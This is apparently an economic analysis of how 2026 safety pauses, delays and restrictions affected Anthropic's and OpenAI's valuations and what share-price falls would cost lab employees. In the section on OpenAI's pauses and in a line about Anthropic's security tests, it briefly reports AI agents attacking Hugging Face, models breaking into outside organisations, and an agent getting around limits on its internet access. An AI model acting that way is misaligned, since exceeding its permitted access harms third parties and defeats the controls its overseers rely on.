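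Tech Trenches concluded that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". This is a little too strong, because a small cost would not have been visible in the share price. A safer conclusion is that investors didn't treat a short, already disclosed delay as a disaster. Staff who worry about the value of their shares can take some comfort from that, but it is no guide to how investors would react to a delay of a year.

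A cleaner test could come in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work isn't ready. An extension would give investors new information, with no MSCI purchases on the same day. It would also matter more, because rivals would have had longer to catch up. WPXI reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six more weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did in late 2025.

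### Two weeks of trading

The rise on 30 November was one of several large moves that had no obvious link to speed or regulation.

| Date | Share price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | offer price |
| 19 November | opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | first day of trading |
| 24 November | fell below $83.00 | first time under the offer price |
| 25 November | low of $73.85, closed at about $82.80 | rebound during the day |
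| 27 November | closed at $91.88 | up 11% |
| 30 November | closed at $106.45 | second essay, MSCI purchases |
| 2 December | closed at about $111.80 | |
| 3 December | high of $123.20, closed at $121.04 | Nasdaq 100 entry announced |

Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* reports that the shares traded between $92.72 and $115.10 on the first day, and that 857.3 million changed hands. The whole offering was 980 million shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% the same day, so the wider market may explain part of the slide from the opening price, but only a small part.

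Anthropic's share price rose 67% in five sessions, from its low on 25 November to its high on 3 December. The value of the shares covered by staff options and RSUs rose by $138 billion, from $207 billion to $345 billion, or about $26 million per employee on average. The price moved about as much as it would under a permanent cap on capability in the worked example, although Anthropic's models, its rivals and the law changed little over those days.

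Some of this comes from disagreement about what the company is worth. In the two weeks after the listing, analysts' published price targets ranged from $120, at Wedbush, to $300, at Arete Research. When informed people disagree that much, a modest change in who is buying can move the price substantially.

Extending the event window doesn't solve the problem, because a longer window would include more noise from December. As many as 303 million previously restricted shares and other securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, increasing the number of freely traded shares by almost a third. The Nasdaq 100 purchases follow six days later. CNA reported that on 3 December alone the company was on course to add about $140 billion in market value, eight times the largest estimate in the worked example for a six-week delay.

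### Why suppliers fell in September

Investors reacted very differently to Amodei's first essay on the subject, which he published on Saturday 12 September. When markets opened on Monday, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, fell about 13%. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean companies that make memory chips for AI servers, each fell more than 4%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded.

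*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He said explicitly that his proposal did not mean halting training.

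Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk said Amodei was right. Investors had assumed for years that the labs would race whatever their leaders said about safety, but three of those leaders had now endorsed slowing down within a few hours of each other.

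That agreement helps to explain which shares fell. If Anthropic had slowed down alone, OpenAI should have gained customers, which would have helped SoftBank. Memory makers would have lost little business, since they sell to the whole industry and another lab would have bought the chips. Only a slowdown across the industry should hurt both SoftBank and the memory makers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI's investors | Chip and memory makers |
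|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if Anthropic slows alone | down | up | little change |
| Expected if every lab slows | down | down | down |
| 14 September | not listed | SoftBank down about 13% | Samsung and SK Hynix down over 4% |
| 30 November | up 15.9% | no listed price for OpenAI | Nvidia up 1.4%, Micron up 6.7% |

The September row matches an industry-wide slowdown. The November row matches neither pattern, which further suggests that news about pacing wasn't the main influence on prices that day. SK Hynix and Micron sell the same kind of memory to the same sort of customer, so it would have been odd for investors to buy Micron in November if they believed labs would soon train less.

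The size of SoftBank's fall is harder to explain than its direction. SoftBank has borrowed to invest, which magnifies its losses. Suppose, for illustration, that it had $25 of debt for every $100 of assets, and that $40 of those assets was its stake in OpenAI. For OpenAI alone to cause a 13% fall in SoftBank's shares, the stake would have to lose $9.75, or about a quarter of its value. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, this would mean that a proposal with no legal force reduced the company's value by more than $200 billion.

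The example lab would lose 9% of its value if every lab stopped for a year and 17% if they all stopped for two, so a loss of a quarter is more than even a certain two-year halt would cause. SoftBank owns other assets that depend on AI, including most of the chip designer Arm, and these presumably fell too. Some shareholders may have worried about its debts. SoftBank's fall probably reflects its finances as much as the cost of slowing down.

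The falls in the memory makers' shares are also raw figures, and they are hard to adjust for the wider market. Samsung and SK Hynix make up so much of the South Korean market that the index falls when they do, so subtracting the market's return would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Monday prices in Seoul also reflect what happened in New York late on the previous Friday.

A real slowdown would reduce suppliers' orders, but no such drop had appeared by the end of November. On the day of the second essay, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was up 103% to $115.8 billion. That is weak evidence about the labs' plans, because chip companies' revenue comes from orders placed months earlier. Anthropic's total computing commitments are a better guide, and they were still growing in November, two months after its chief executive had called for a slower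 pace.

Nvidia's shares nevertheless lost more than a quarter of their value in November, their worst month since April 2022. A company's shares can fall that much even when its sales double, if investors lower their expectations for later years. The falls of 14 September therefore also deserve some weight, despite the missing orders. Suppliers' shares depend on how much computing power the labs will buy for years to come, and a credible agreement to slow down could change that outlook long before anyone cancelled a contract.

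### How investors price a lead

News about pacing mixes several effects, so it helps to look at days when the news was only about competition. Anthropic's third-quarter results are one candidate, because the company had trailed OpenAI in practical quality for part of that quarter. But a conventional event study is impossible because Anthropic published the results on 2 November, seventeen days before its shares began trading.

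The nearest substitute is the 4% fall that thezvi estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as the company's valuation. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $60 billion, and it reflects only how far the quarter fell short of investors' expectations. The loss in value from having fallen behind could be several times larger and would have entered the price gradually during the summer. Even the 4% is rough, because far fewer people bet in such markets than trade a large company's shares.

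The largest reaction to a rival's model came in January 2025. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best model at reasoning, and said the final training run of the model R1 was built on had cost less than $6 million. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.1%. Subtracting the index's fall gives Nvidia an abnormal return of about minus 14 percentage points, or minus 11 with a β of 2.

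DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, on 20 January, and Nvidia's shares rose in the two sessions that followed. A researcher who measured the reaction from the release date would have concluded that a cheap Chinese rival was good for Nvidia. Most investors seem to have grasped the release's significance only over the following weekend, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of the download charts. News about AI is often public long before people agree on what it means, so measuring share prices over a single day can miss the reaction entirely.

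The sell-off reflected fear that labs would buy fewer chips if a good model needed so little computing power, more than concern about labs losing their lead. Apple rose about 3% and Meta about 2% on the same day, which makes sense if cheaper models help companies that mainly use AI in other products. DeepSeek had narrowed the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, but both were private, so the share-price data don't include them.

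Nvidia rose almost 9% the next day and had regained its earlier price by the summer. People who cite the episode as evidence that a lost lead destroys value should account for that recovery. Investors may have overreacted, or they may have been right to worry given what they knew, and then learned that cheaper models led customers to use more AI and therefore more chips. Either way, an employee who couldn't sell for six months would have lost nothing by having to wait.

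### Studies of many companies or many releases

A single case is weak evidence, so academic researchers compare many shares or many events. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, compares many shares. It ranks listed US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do, then compares the returns of the most and least exposed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The most exposed companies' daily returns were about 0.4 percentage points higher. A difference that small would be undetectable in one share, but averaging across many companies cancels much of the noise.

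The result concerns companies that might use AI, so it is only weak evidence about the companies that build it. It does show that investors were pricing in faster AI progress across the economy from very early on. Anything that slowed that progress would presumably lower share prices, with losses for a much larger group of shareholders than lab employees.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. A bond's yield is the interest rate it pays at its current price. In standard economic theory, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so news of an approaching boom should push long-term yields up. News of an approaching catastrophe should do the same, because people who expect to die soon also have less reason to save.

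Andrews and Farboodi found instead that long-term yields on government and corporate bonds fell, on average, after the AI model releases and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either lowered their forecasts of economic growth or came to see an extreme outcome, good or bad, as less likely. This is some evidence against the idea that each release persuades investors that AGI is near, and therefore against the claim that lab valuations rest heavily on a small chance of enormous profits.

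The study's findings are tentative because it covers a limited number of releases over two years, and bond yields respond far more to inflation figures and central banks than to AI. Bond investors may also have been slower than shareholders to take AI seriously. The releases came before AI began doing a large part of the labs' own research, so the same test on 2026 models might give a different result.

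Lower bond yields would also have raised the labs' value regardless of their leads, because investors discount distant profits at a rate that depends partly on those yields. If that rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point, profits ten years away become worth about 1% more. A lab's shares could therefore rise after a rival's release just because yields had fallen.

Laws are harder to study than model releases because they rarely come as a surprise. The EU negotiated its AI Act in public for years. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, on 29 September 2024, but he had publicly expressed doubts about it nearly two weeks earlier. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems was more of a surprise, but it was not binding.

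None of the leading independent labs was listed at the time of these events, so any test has to rely on companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft. If a law cut the value of a company's AI business by 5%, and that business made up a fifth of the company's value, the shares should fall by 1%. If their abnormal returns typically vary by 1.7% a day, a researcher would need about a dozen equally surprising laws to be confident of detecting that fall. Big technology shares tend to move together, which limits how much adding more companies helps. A study could therefore find "no significant reaction" to one of these laws even if the law had cost the company tens of billions of dollars.

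## What happened to valuations while labs were paused, restricted or overtaken

Funding rounds, share sales and Anthropic's listing provide a valuation every few months, which can show a slowly building cost that daily returns miss. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work, the US government restricted Anthropic twice, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value. Both companies were worth far more at the end of that period than at the start.

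### Anthropic's setbacks

The table shows Anthropic's valuation divided by its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The run rate for March 2025 is a range because the rate roughly doubled in the first months of that year.

| Date | Valuation | Share price | Run rate | Valuation ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $5.61 | $1–2 billion | 31–62 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $14.10 | $5 billion | 37 |
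| February 2026 | $380 billion | $25.91 | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $58.90 | about $46 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 (listing) | about $1,500 billion | $83.00 | $81 billion | 18 |

The last valuation is fully diluted, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* explains. Over the whole period, Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold but its share price rose only about 15-fold, because the company issued new shares to investors and staff. Employees gain only from the share price, so the rise in valuation overstates their gains.

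The first setback came about two weeks after the February funding round. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can push military contractors to drop it. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or 1.4% of its run rate, so losing military contractors as customers was the larger danger.

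A federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which also lists the case as closed. The dispute may not have ended, though, since Anthropic still warned investors about it in October.

Anthropic's staff sold shares in April at $25.91, a price taken from the February funding round, before the ban, so the sale doesn't show that investors were unconcerned about the ban. Amazon's new investment that month is better evidence. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes Amazon committing up to $25 billion, $5 billion of it immediately, while Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon was partly securing a customer, but it would hardly have invested if it expected the ban to ruin Anthropic. In May, with the dispute unresolved, new investors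 paid more than twice the February price.

In June, US export restrictions forced Anthropic to take its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. No other setback that year took new models away from customers in general, so this is the closest case to a law that stops a lab from selling its best work. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply the next quarter, but thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra, and doesn't mention the export restrictions.

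In the summer, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during security tests, and it paused external cyber evaluations and some riskier training for several weeks.

None of this seems to have driven away many customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900. Prospective buyers were still discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion in early October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. That was double the May figure, although nobody had yet invested at that valuation.

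### What holding back Mythos cost

According to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, Anthropic limited Mythos to partners working on cyber defence between February and June while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. It expanded this group of partners to 150 organisations.

Amodei's claim that this probably erased much of a several-month lead comes from an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against the company.

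Amodei described the loss from the Mythos decision in time rather than dollars, so any dollar figure involves guesswork. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. If general sales of Mythos would have raised that revenue by 25%, the company gave up about $4 billion, or 0.3% of its value at the listing. The 25% is probably too high, because the company was short of computing power and Mythos customers might have displaced others.

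The lost lead could have cost Anthropic much more than the lost sales. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, so the four-month wait took up about half the time it could have sold the model without a close competitor. This fits Amodei's description, but the comparison covers only one skill. Anthropic also wants binding rules for every lab, which gives it a reason to emphasise how quickly others can copy dangerous abilities.

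Even so, a lead that would have disappeared within a year is worth only a small part of the company. In the worked example of a $1,500 billion lab, delaying all future profits by four months costs 3% of its value. Holding back Mythos delayed one model and not necessarily later ones, so the wait alone should cost less than that. The total loss could exceed 3% only if Anthropic permanently lost customers who would have adopted Mythos and stayed.

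Holding Mythos back may also have helped the share price. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought in April that the unusual decision could benefit the company in the long run. By announcing that a model was too dangerous to sell, Anthropic told investors that it had something very capable and would probably sell it later. Those who invested in May could count on some of that future income, so the price they paid doesn't show whether they thought the decision hurt Anthropic or helped by advertising its model.

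The cost of such decisions also depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi agrees that Amodei's nine decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. If releasing Mythos early would have led to a major cyberattack, holding it back was probably the cheaper choice for shareholders too.

### OpenAI's pauses and its price

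After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on training its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

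By late September, when much of this was public, OpenAI was in talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It later cut its target to $15–20 billion, and the first investors sent about $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* later put the total at $15 billion.

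These figures come from unnamed sources, and The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* found no written confirmation from OpenAI. If the figures are right, investors who knew about the pauses and the shelved model invested at a valuation 47% above March's. In August, OpenAI had bought staff shares at the March price, so employees who sold then missed the rise on those shares.

OpenAI publishes less about its revenue than Anthropic does, so the next table uses whichever figure is closest to each date.

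| Date | Valuation | Revenue used | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | about $13 billion, for all of 2025 | 38 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $27 billion, second quarter × 4 | 32 |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | $40 billion, third quarter × 4 | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1,250 billion | $50 billion, run rate given to investors in October | 25 |

OpenAI's multiple was low in August mostly because its revenue had grown by about half since the previous quarter while its valuation still dated from March. Investors raised the multiple in November, after the pauses.

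Sales continued during the pauses because the products customers were using weren't affected. The Paypers reported that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and that its run rate would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to follow that model. If OpenAI loses customers because it shelved GPT-6.1, that would happen once Astra seems outdated, after the November funding round.

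Two reports explain the cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion without mentioning the training pauses or the shelved model, though it could be a delayed effect of the pauses. Nairametrics attributed OpenAI's smaller round to worries about spending on AI infrastructure, and Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026) cited a slump in AI shares.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on schedule in September, so if the pauses had worried investors, expectations for OpenAI should have fallen further than those for Anthropic. Instead, expectations for OpenAI fell by 11%, while the valuation that buyers discussed for Anthropic fell by at least 35%, from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in early November. Measured from the $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion that buyers discussed in late October, Anthropic's fall was about 14%.

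The comparison doesn't prove that the pauses didn't lower valuations. The $1.4 trillion valuation emerged after OpenAI had announced most of them, so it may already have reflected any loss they caused. Both starting figures also came from talks rather than completed deals, and the $2 trillion was the most buyers would consider.

### Losses these prices could hide

Anthropic's share price more than tripled between February and the listing, from $25.91 to $83. If its setbacks had cost shareholders a fifth of the company's value, the price without them would have been about $104, a fourfold rise. Either rise is believable for a company whose run rate grew almost sixfold over the same months. The valuations therefore can't rule out a 20% loss, which would have been more than $350 billion at the listing.

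The usual comparison, with a similar company that had no setbacks, isn't possible because Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of larger groups. OpenAI and Anthropic are poor controls for each other, because a pause at one may send customers to the other. With only two companies, a single successful product can also outweigh all other effects on valuations.

The labs chose when to pause, so a forced stop would probably hurt valuations more than these pauses did. OpenAI had just launched a strong model when it stopped most of its advanced training in September. Anthropic held back Mythos while demand for its other models was growing quickly. A lab that was losing customers might not have chosen to pause, but a regulator could force it to.

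The pauses were also short. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing. The delays affected a training run and the general release of some newer models. The training delay reported in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, was also voluntary, and Amodei announced it in full only after the listing.

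No government has yet imposed a binding limit on training at either company. The restrictions on Anthropic limited who could buy or use its models, but it could keep developing new ones. A law that held every lab at its current level for a year would affect the future profits that make up most of the valuation, and nothing like that happened during these months.

Some of the buyers had their own reasons to pay a high price. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported that Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD took part in a $26 billion private share sale alongside Anthropic's listing. All four sell computing power or chips to AI companies. They might accept a poor return on the shares if their money helps a customer keep buying, so a setback that worried ordinary investors might matter less to them.

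### Revenue or expectations of AGI

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose 5.8-fold between February and the listing, while its valuation rose 3.9-fold, so investors paid about a third less for each dollar of revenue. At February's multiple of 27 times revenue, the company would have been worth about $2.2 trillion. Revenue growth can account for the entire rise in valuation, even if investors' hopes for AGI did not increase.

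A falling multiple is still compatible with large hopes for AGI. Suppose a lab's valuation consists of a fixed amount for a distant jackpot, plus a constant multiple of its revenue. As revenue grows, the fixed amount becomes a smaller part of the total and the overall multiple falls, even if investors think AGI is as likely as before. Fitting this to Anthropic's February and November figures gives:

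valuation = $146 billion + 16.7 × run rate

For May, the formula gives $914 billion, about 5% below the actual valuation. By this rough estimate, the part of Anthropic's value unrelated to revenue fell from nearly 40% in February to 10% at the listing. But slower growth would also reduce the valuation multiple, so that part might not exist.

The formula also can't show how much AI progress investors assumed when they paid a multiple of 16.7. Goldman Sachs doesn't expect Anthropic to generate more cash in a year than it spends until 2030, according to Mint. Investors at the listing were therefore paying for profits from models that don't exist yet, with current revenue as their evidence. Better AI both raises sales and makes AGI look closer, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

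Revenue explains very little of how a valuation changes over a few weeks. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October, but the valuation that buyers discussed fell from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.25 trillion in early November, or from 28 to 15 times run rate. The listing soon reversed much of that fall. Changes this large must come mainly from shifts in what investors expect in later years or in how much risk they will accept.

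Some of the change may have reflected expectations about regulation. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, and Інше ТВ reported fears that the results would make data centres harder to build. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) described many of the winning Democrats as sceptical of data centres, but also mentioned investors' concern that debt and spending were growing too fast.

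This is probably the best sign from 2026 that looser or stricter rules affect what the labs are worth. But these rules would limit where companies can build, not what their models can do. They could even help a lab that had already secured enough computing power, because its rivals would struggle to add more. The fall also reflected fears about both politics and debt, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of either one.

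### What OpenAI lost by falling behind

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was worth 2.7 times as much as Anthropic. By May 2026, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, 13% more than OpenAI's most recent valuation. Its lead in revenue was much larger, with $11.6 billion in the second quarter compared with about $6.7 billion at OpenAI.

Anthropic passed OpenAI in value while it was still withholding Mythos from most customers. The Claude models it was already selling were evidently good enough to win business without it. This is evidence against the idea that a few months' delay to one model decides which lab succeeds. It is weaker evidence about a pause in training, since Anthropic kept working on new models throughout.

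Anthropic's weak third quarter gives some idea of how much revenue a lab loses when it briefly falls behind a rival. Its revenue grew by 47%, compared with about 50% for OpenAI, and it added more revenue than OpenAI did, about $5.4 billion against $3.3 billion. Business customers may have been slow to switch, or may have expected Anthropic to catch up soon. In thezvi's view, Opus 5.5 put Anthropic back in front by late September, less than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out.

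Investors also paid less per dollar of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI. At November 2026 prices, Anthropic was valued at 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue and OpenAI at 31 times. The gap is surprising because OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, while Anthropic lost $567 million. One possible reason is that only 8.5% of ChatGPT's roughly 1.2 billion weekly users pay, so OpenAI could earn much more from its existing users. Private investors often get protections that ordinary shareholders don't, which can also make a private valuation look higher than a public one.

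OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion while Anthropic overtook it, but its share of the two companies' combined value fell from 73% in autumn 2025 to about 45% when Anthropic listed in November. With 73% of the November total, OpenAI would have been worth about $2 trillion, so by this measure it was worth 38% less than if it had kept its position.

That figure probably overestimates how much value a lab loses when it loses its lead. It is based on the assumption that the combined value would have been as large without Anthropic's success, but many of Anthropic's customers might not have bought from OpenAI instead. OpenAI also fell behind mainly because of Anthropic's sales to businesses, and it had lost its lead before its pauses began. Still, the figure shows that a lab can lose a great deal relative to a rival during a boom without its employees' wealth falling.

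OpenAI's shareholders gained less than the rise in its valuation, because the company issued many new shares. In March 2026, new investors valued it at $730 billion before their money went in, 46% more than in October 2025. By November 2026 the share price had risen another 47%. An employee who held the same shares throughout would have seen their value slightly more than double. Anthropic's share price rose almost sixfold between September 2025 and its listing.

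## What a fall in the company's value would cost an individual employee

The setbacks of 2026 may have cost lab staff a lot of money, but the companies grew so fast that their shares rose anyway, which hid any loss. If growth slows, a similar setback would reduce the value of the shares an employee already owns. The harm to her would depend on how quickly she can sell, what else she owns and how much of the equity she plans to keep.

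### When staff can sell

Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. The market strategist Michael Kramer expects those results in January, according to Financial Express. Anthropic will also decide around then whether to extend its training delay, so employees may get their best chance to sell within weeks of that decision. Anyone who knew the decision before investors did couldn't lawfully trade on it.

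They would also be selling at the same time as many others. Up to 1.7 billion restricted shares become eligible for sale just after the annual results, compared with 980 million sold in the offering. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the shares fell as much as 10% before the market opened on the day after the listing because investors feared that insiders would sell. An employee who waits for the January window may therefore get a lower price even if nothing has changed at the lab.

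Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, explained in Mint that most staff need a trading plan to sell the remaining 55%, and that they can set one up only during a five-day window around each quarterly report. Many must then wait 60 days before selling, so someone who just misses a window could be unable to sell for about five months. Companies usually apply such rules only to senior managers. Greenip thought that applying them to all staff would let Anthropic's executives speak more openly with employees about sensitive business information.

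A trading plan helps an employee mainly by turning some of her shares into cash before the price falls. It doesn't protect the shares she still holds. If the plan sells 1,000 shares a month at the market price, the sales continue after bad news, but at the lower price. If she set a minimum price of $80 and the shares drop to $60, she sells nothing.

OpenAI's staff have no fixed dates for selling their shares, because the company decides when to hold a tender offer. After a serious setback, it might postpone the next offer or set a lower price, while the paper value of an employee's shares still appeared unchanged. A stock market listing would give the shares a market price, but probably also a lock-up period when staff couldn't sell.

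### Insurance and loans

An employee who can't sell her shares might try to insure them with a put option, which is the right to sell a share at a fixed price for a set time. A one-year put at $83 would let her sell for $83 even if the market price fell to $40. But puts cost more when the share price is more volatile. Anthropic's daily returns had a standard deviation of at least 5.6% in the first two weeks of trading. At that volatility, the put would cost about a third of the share price under the standard option-pricing formula, which is almost as much as she might lose if Anthropic alone paused for a year.

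Many listed companies forbid staff from buying such protection, since an insured employee no longer loses money when the shares fall. It isn't clear whether Anthropic does. Before the listing, any transfer of its stock, "or any interest" in it, was void without the board's approval, according to a company notice quoted in Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). That wording probably covered private contracts in which an employee takes cash now and promises to hand over her shares later, which would otherwise have been one way around the ban on selling.

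Mint predicts that staff will eventually also be able to raise cash by borrowing against their shares, but a borrower remains fully exposed to the share price. Suppose an employee borrows $3 million against $10 million of shares and buys a house. If the shares fall 37%, to $6.3 million, the loan rises from 30% of their value to 48%. The lender may then demand part of the money back, even though she can't sell any shares under her trading plan for another two months.

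### What shares are worth to someone who owns little else

A pension fund with 0.5% of its money in Anthropic loses little when the company has a bad month. An Anthropic employee may have 95% of her savings in the company, and it pays her salary too. If its shares collapsed, local house prices might also fall, reducing the value of any home she owns. Mint relayed an analysis by the property company Redfin, which found that current and former Anthropic employees could together afford about 9% of all homes in San Francisco.

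Economists measure the cost of this concentration with a certainty-equivalent value, the amount of guaranteed cash a person would accept in place of a risky holding. *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (Hall and Murphy, 2002) applies the idea to managers who can't sell their options and already have much of their wealth in the same company. Such managers value the options at less than it costs the company to grant them because, unlike outside investors, they can't spread the risk across many companies.

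In a simplified version of the calculation, an employee owns $100 million of shares and has $5 million elsewhere. The shares are equally likely to rise or fall by half before she can sell them, so her total wealth will be either $155 million or $55 million. The average is $105 million, but she would accept a smaller amount if it were guaranteed, because gaining $50 million would improve her life less than losing $50 million would worsen it.

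Economists often represent this with a formula for satisfaction, such as −1/W, where W is total wealth. With that formula, her average satisfaction across the two outcomes is the same as she would get from a guaranteed total wealth of $81.2 million. Subtracting the $5 million she already has gives the shares a value to her of $76.2 million, 24% less than their market value. A more cautious person, with satisfaction of −1/W², would accept about $68 million for the shares.

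With −1/W and two equally likely outcomes, the discount follows a short rule:

discount = f × d²

Here f is the fraction of her wealth in the company's shares, and d is the size of the possible rise or fall.

| Wealth in the company | Shares may move 20% | Shares may move 50% | Shares may move 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 95% | 4% | 24% | 47% |

A longer wait gives the price more time to move, which makes d larger. At the volatility of Anthropic's first two weeks, d is about 36% for a 60-day wait, and an employee with 95% of her wealth in the shares would value them at 12% below the market price. If the volatility halved, the discount would drop to 3%. *Valuing Thinly-Traded Assets* (Longstaff, 2014) uses a more elaborate model of investors who can sell only at certain times and finds that discounts could approach 30 to 50 percent. Anthropic's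 staff can sell part of their vested holdings within months, so their discounts should usually be smaller.

Restrictions on selling also affect what a shareholder should do with the rest of her money. Kahl, Liu and Longstaff (2002), in *Paper Millionaires*, found large effects on both spending and investment, because the shareholder has to offset the risk of the shares and plan for the day she can sell them. So a lab employee should probably avoid Nvidia shares, and shouldn't spend as if her paper wealth were cash.

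Under the theory, a slowdown costs the employee less than the shares lose on the market, because the employee never valued them at their full price. After a 37% fall in the share price, the $100 million holding loses $37 million in market value, but its certainty-equivalent value drops by only about $28 million, from $76.2 million to $48.4 million.

It also gives her a reason to welcome a pause that makes the company safer. Suppose a six-week delay lowers the share price by 1% but prevents enough accidents to reduce d from 50% to 48%. Her shares lose $1 million of market value, but their certainty-equivalent value rises by $1.1 million. An investor with hundreds of other shares would hardly benefit from the lower risk. Nobody knows whether six weeks of safety work would steady the price that much, but an employee's financial interest can differ from an outside shareholder's even when both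 own the same stock.

### Three employees and four falls

The table applies the losses in the worked example of a $1,500 billion lab to three invented Anthropic employees. The first, an early hire, has $100 million of equity at the $83 offer price, all of it vested. The second joined in mid-2024 and has $10 million, of which $6 million has vested. The third joined in May 2026 and has $2 million of RSUs, of which $200,000 has vested. None has sold any shares since the listing.

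| Event and fall in share price | Early hire | 2024 hire | 2026 hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, no customers lost: 1% | loses $1 million, keeps $99 million | loses $100,000, keeps $9.9 million | loses $20,000, keeps $1.98 million |
| One-year delay for every lab: 9% | loses $9 million, keeps $91 million | loses $900,000, keeps $9.1 million | loses $180,000, keeps $1.82 million |
| One-year delay for this lab alone: 37% | loses $37 million, keeps $63 million | loses $3.7 million, keeps $6.3 million | loses $740,000, keeps $1.26 million |
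| Permanent cap that halves future profits: 40% | loses $40 million, keeps $60 million | loses $4 million, keeps $6 million | loses $800,000, keeps $1.2 million |
| Actual rise from low to high, 25 November to 3 December | $59 million | $5.9 million | $1.2 million |

The figures count options as shares, which slightly understates the percentage loss on options. An option with Anthropic's average exercise price of $2.91 loses 38.3% of its gain when the share price falls 37% from $83.

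A year's delay for every lab would lower the company's share price by less than it typically moves in two days. An employee would struggle to notice that loss in her account, let alone trace it to a policy.

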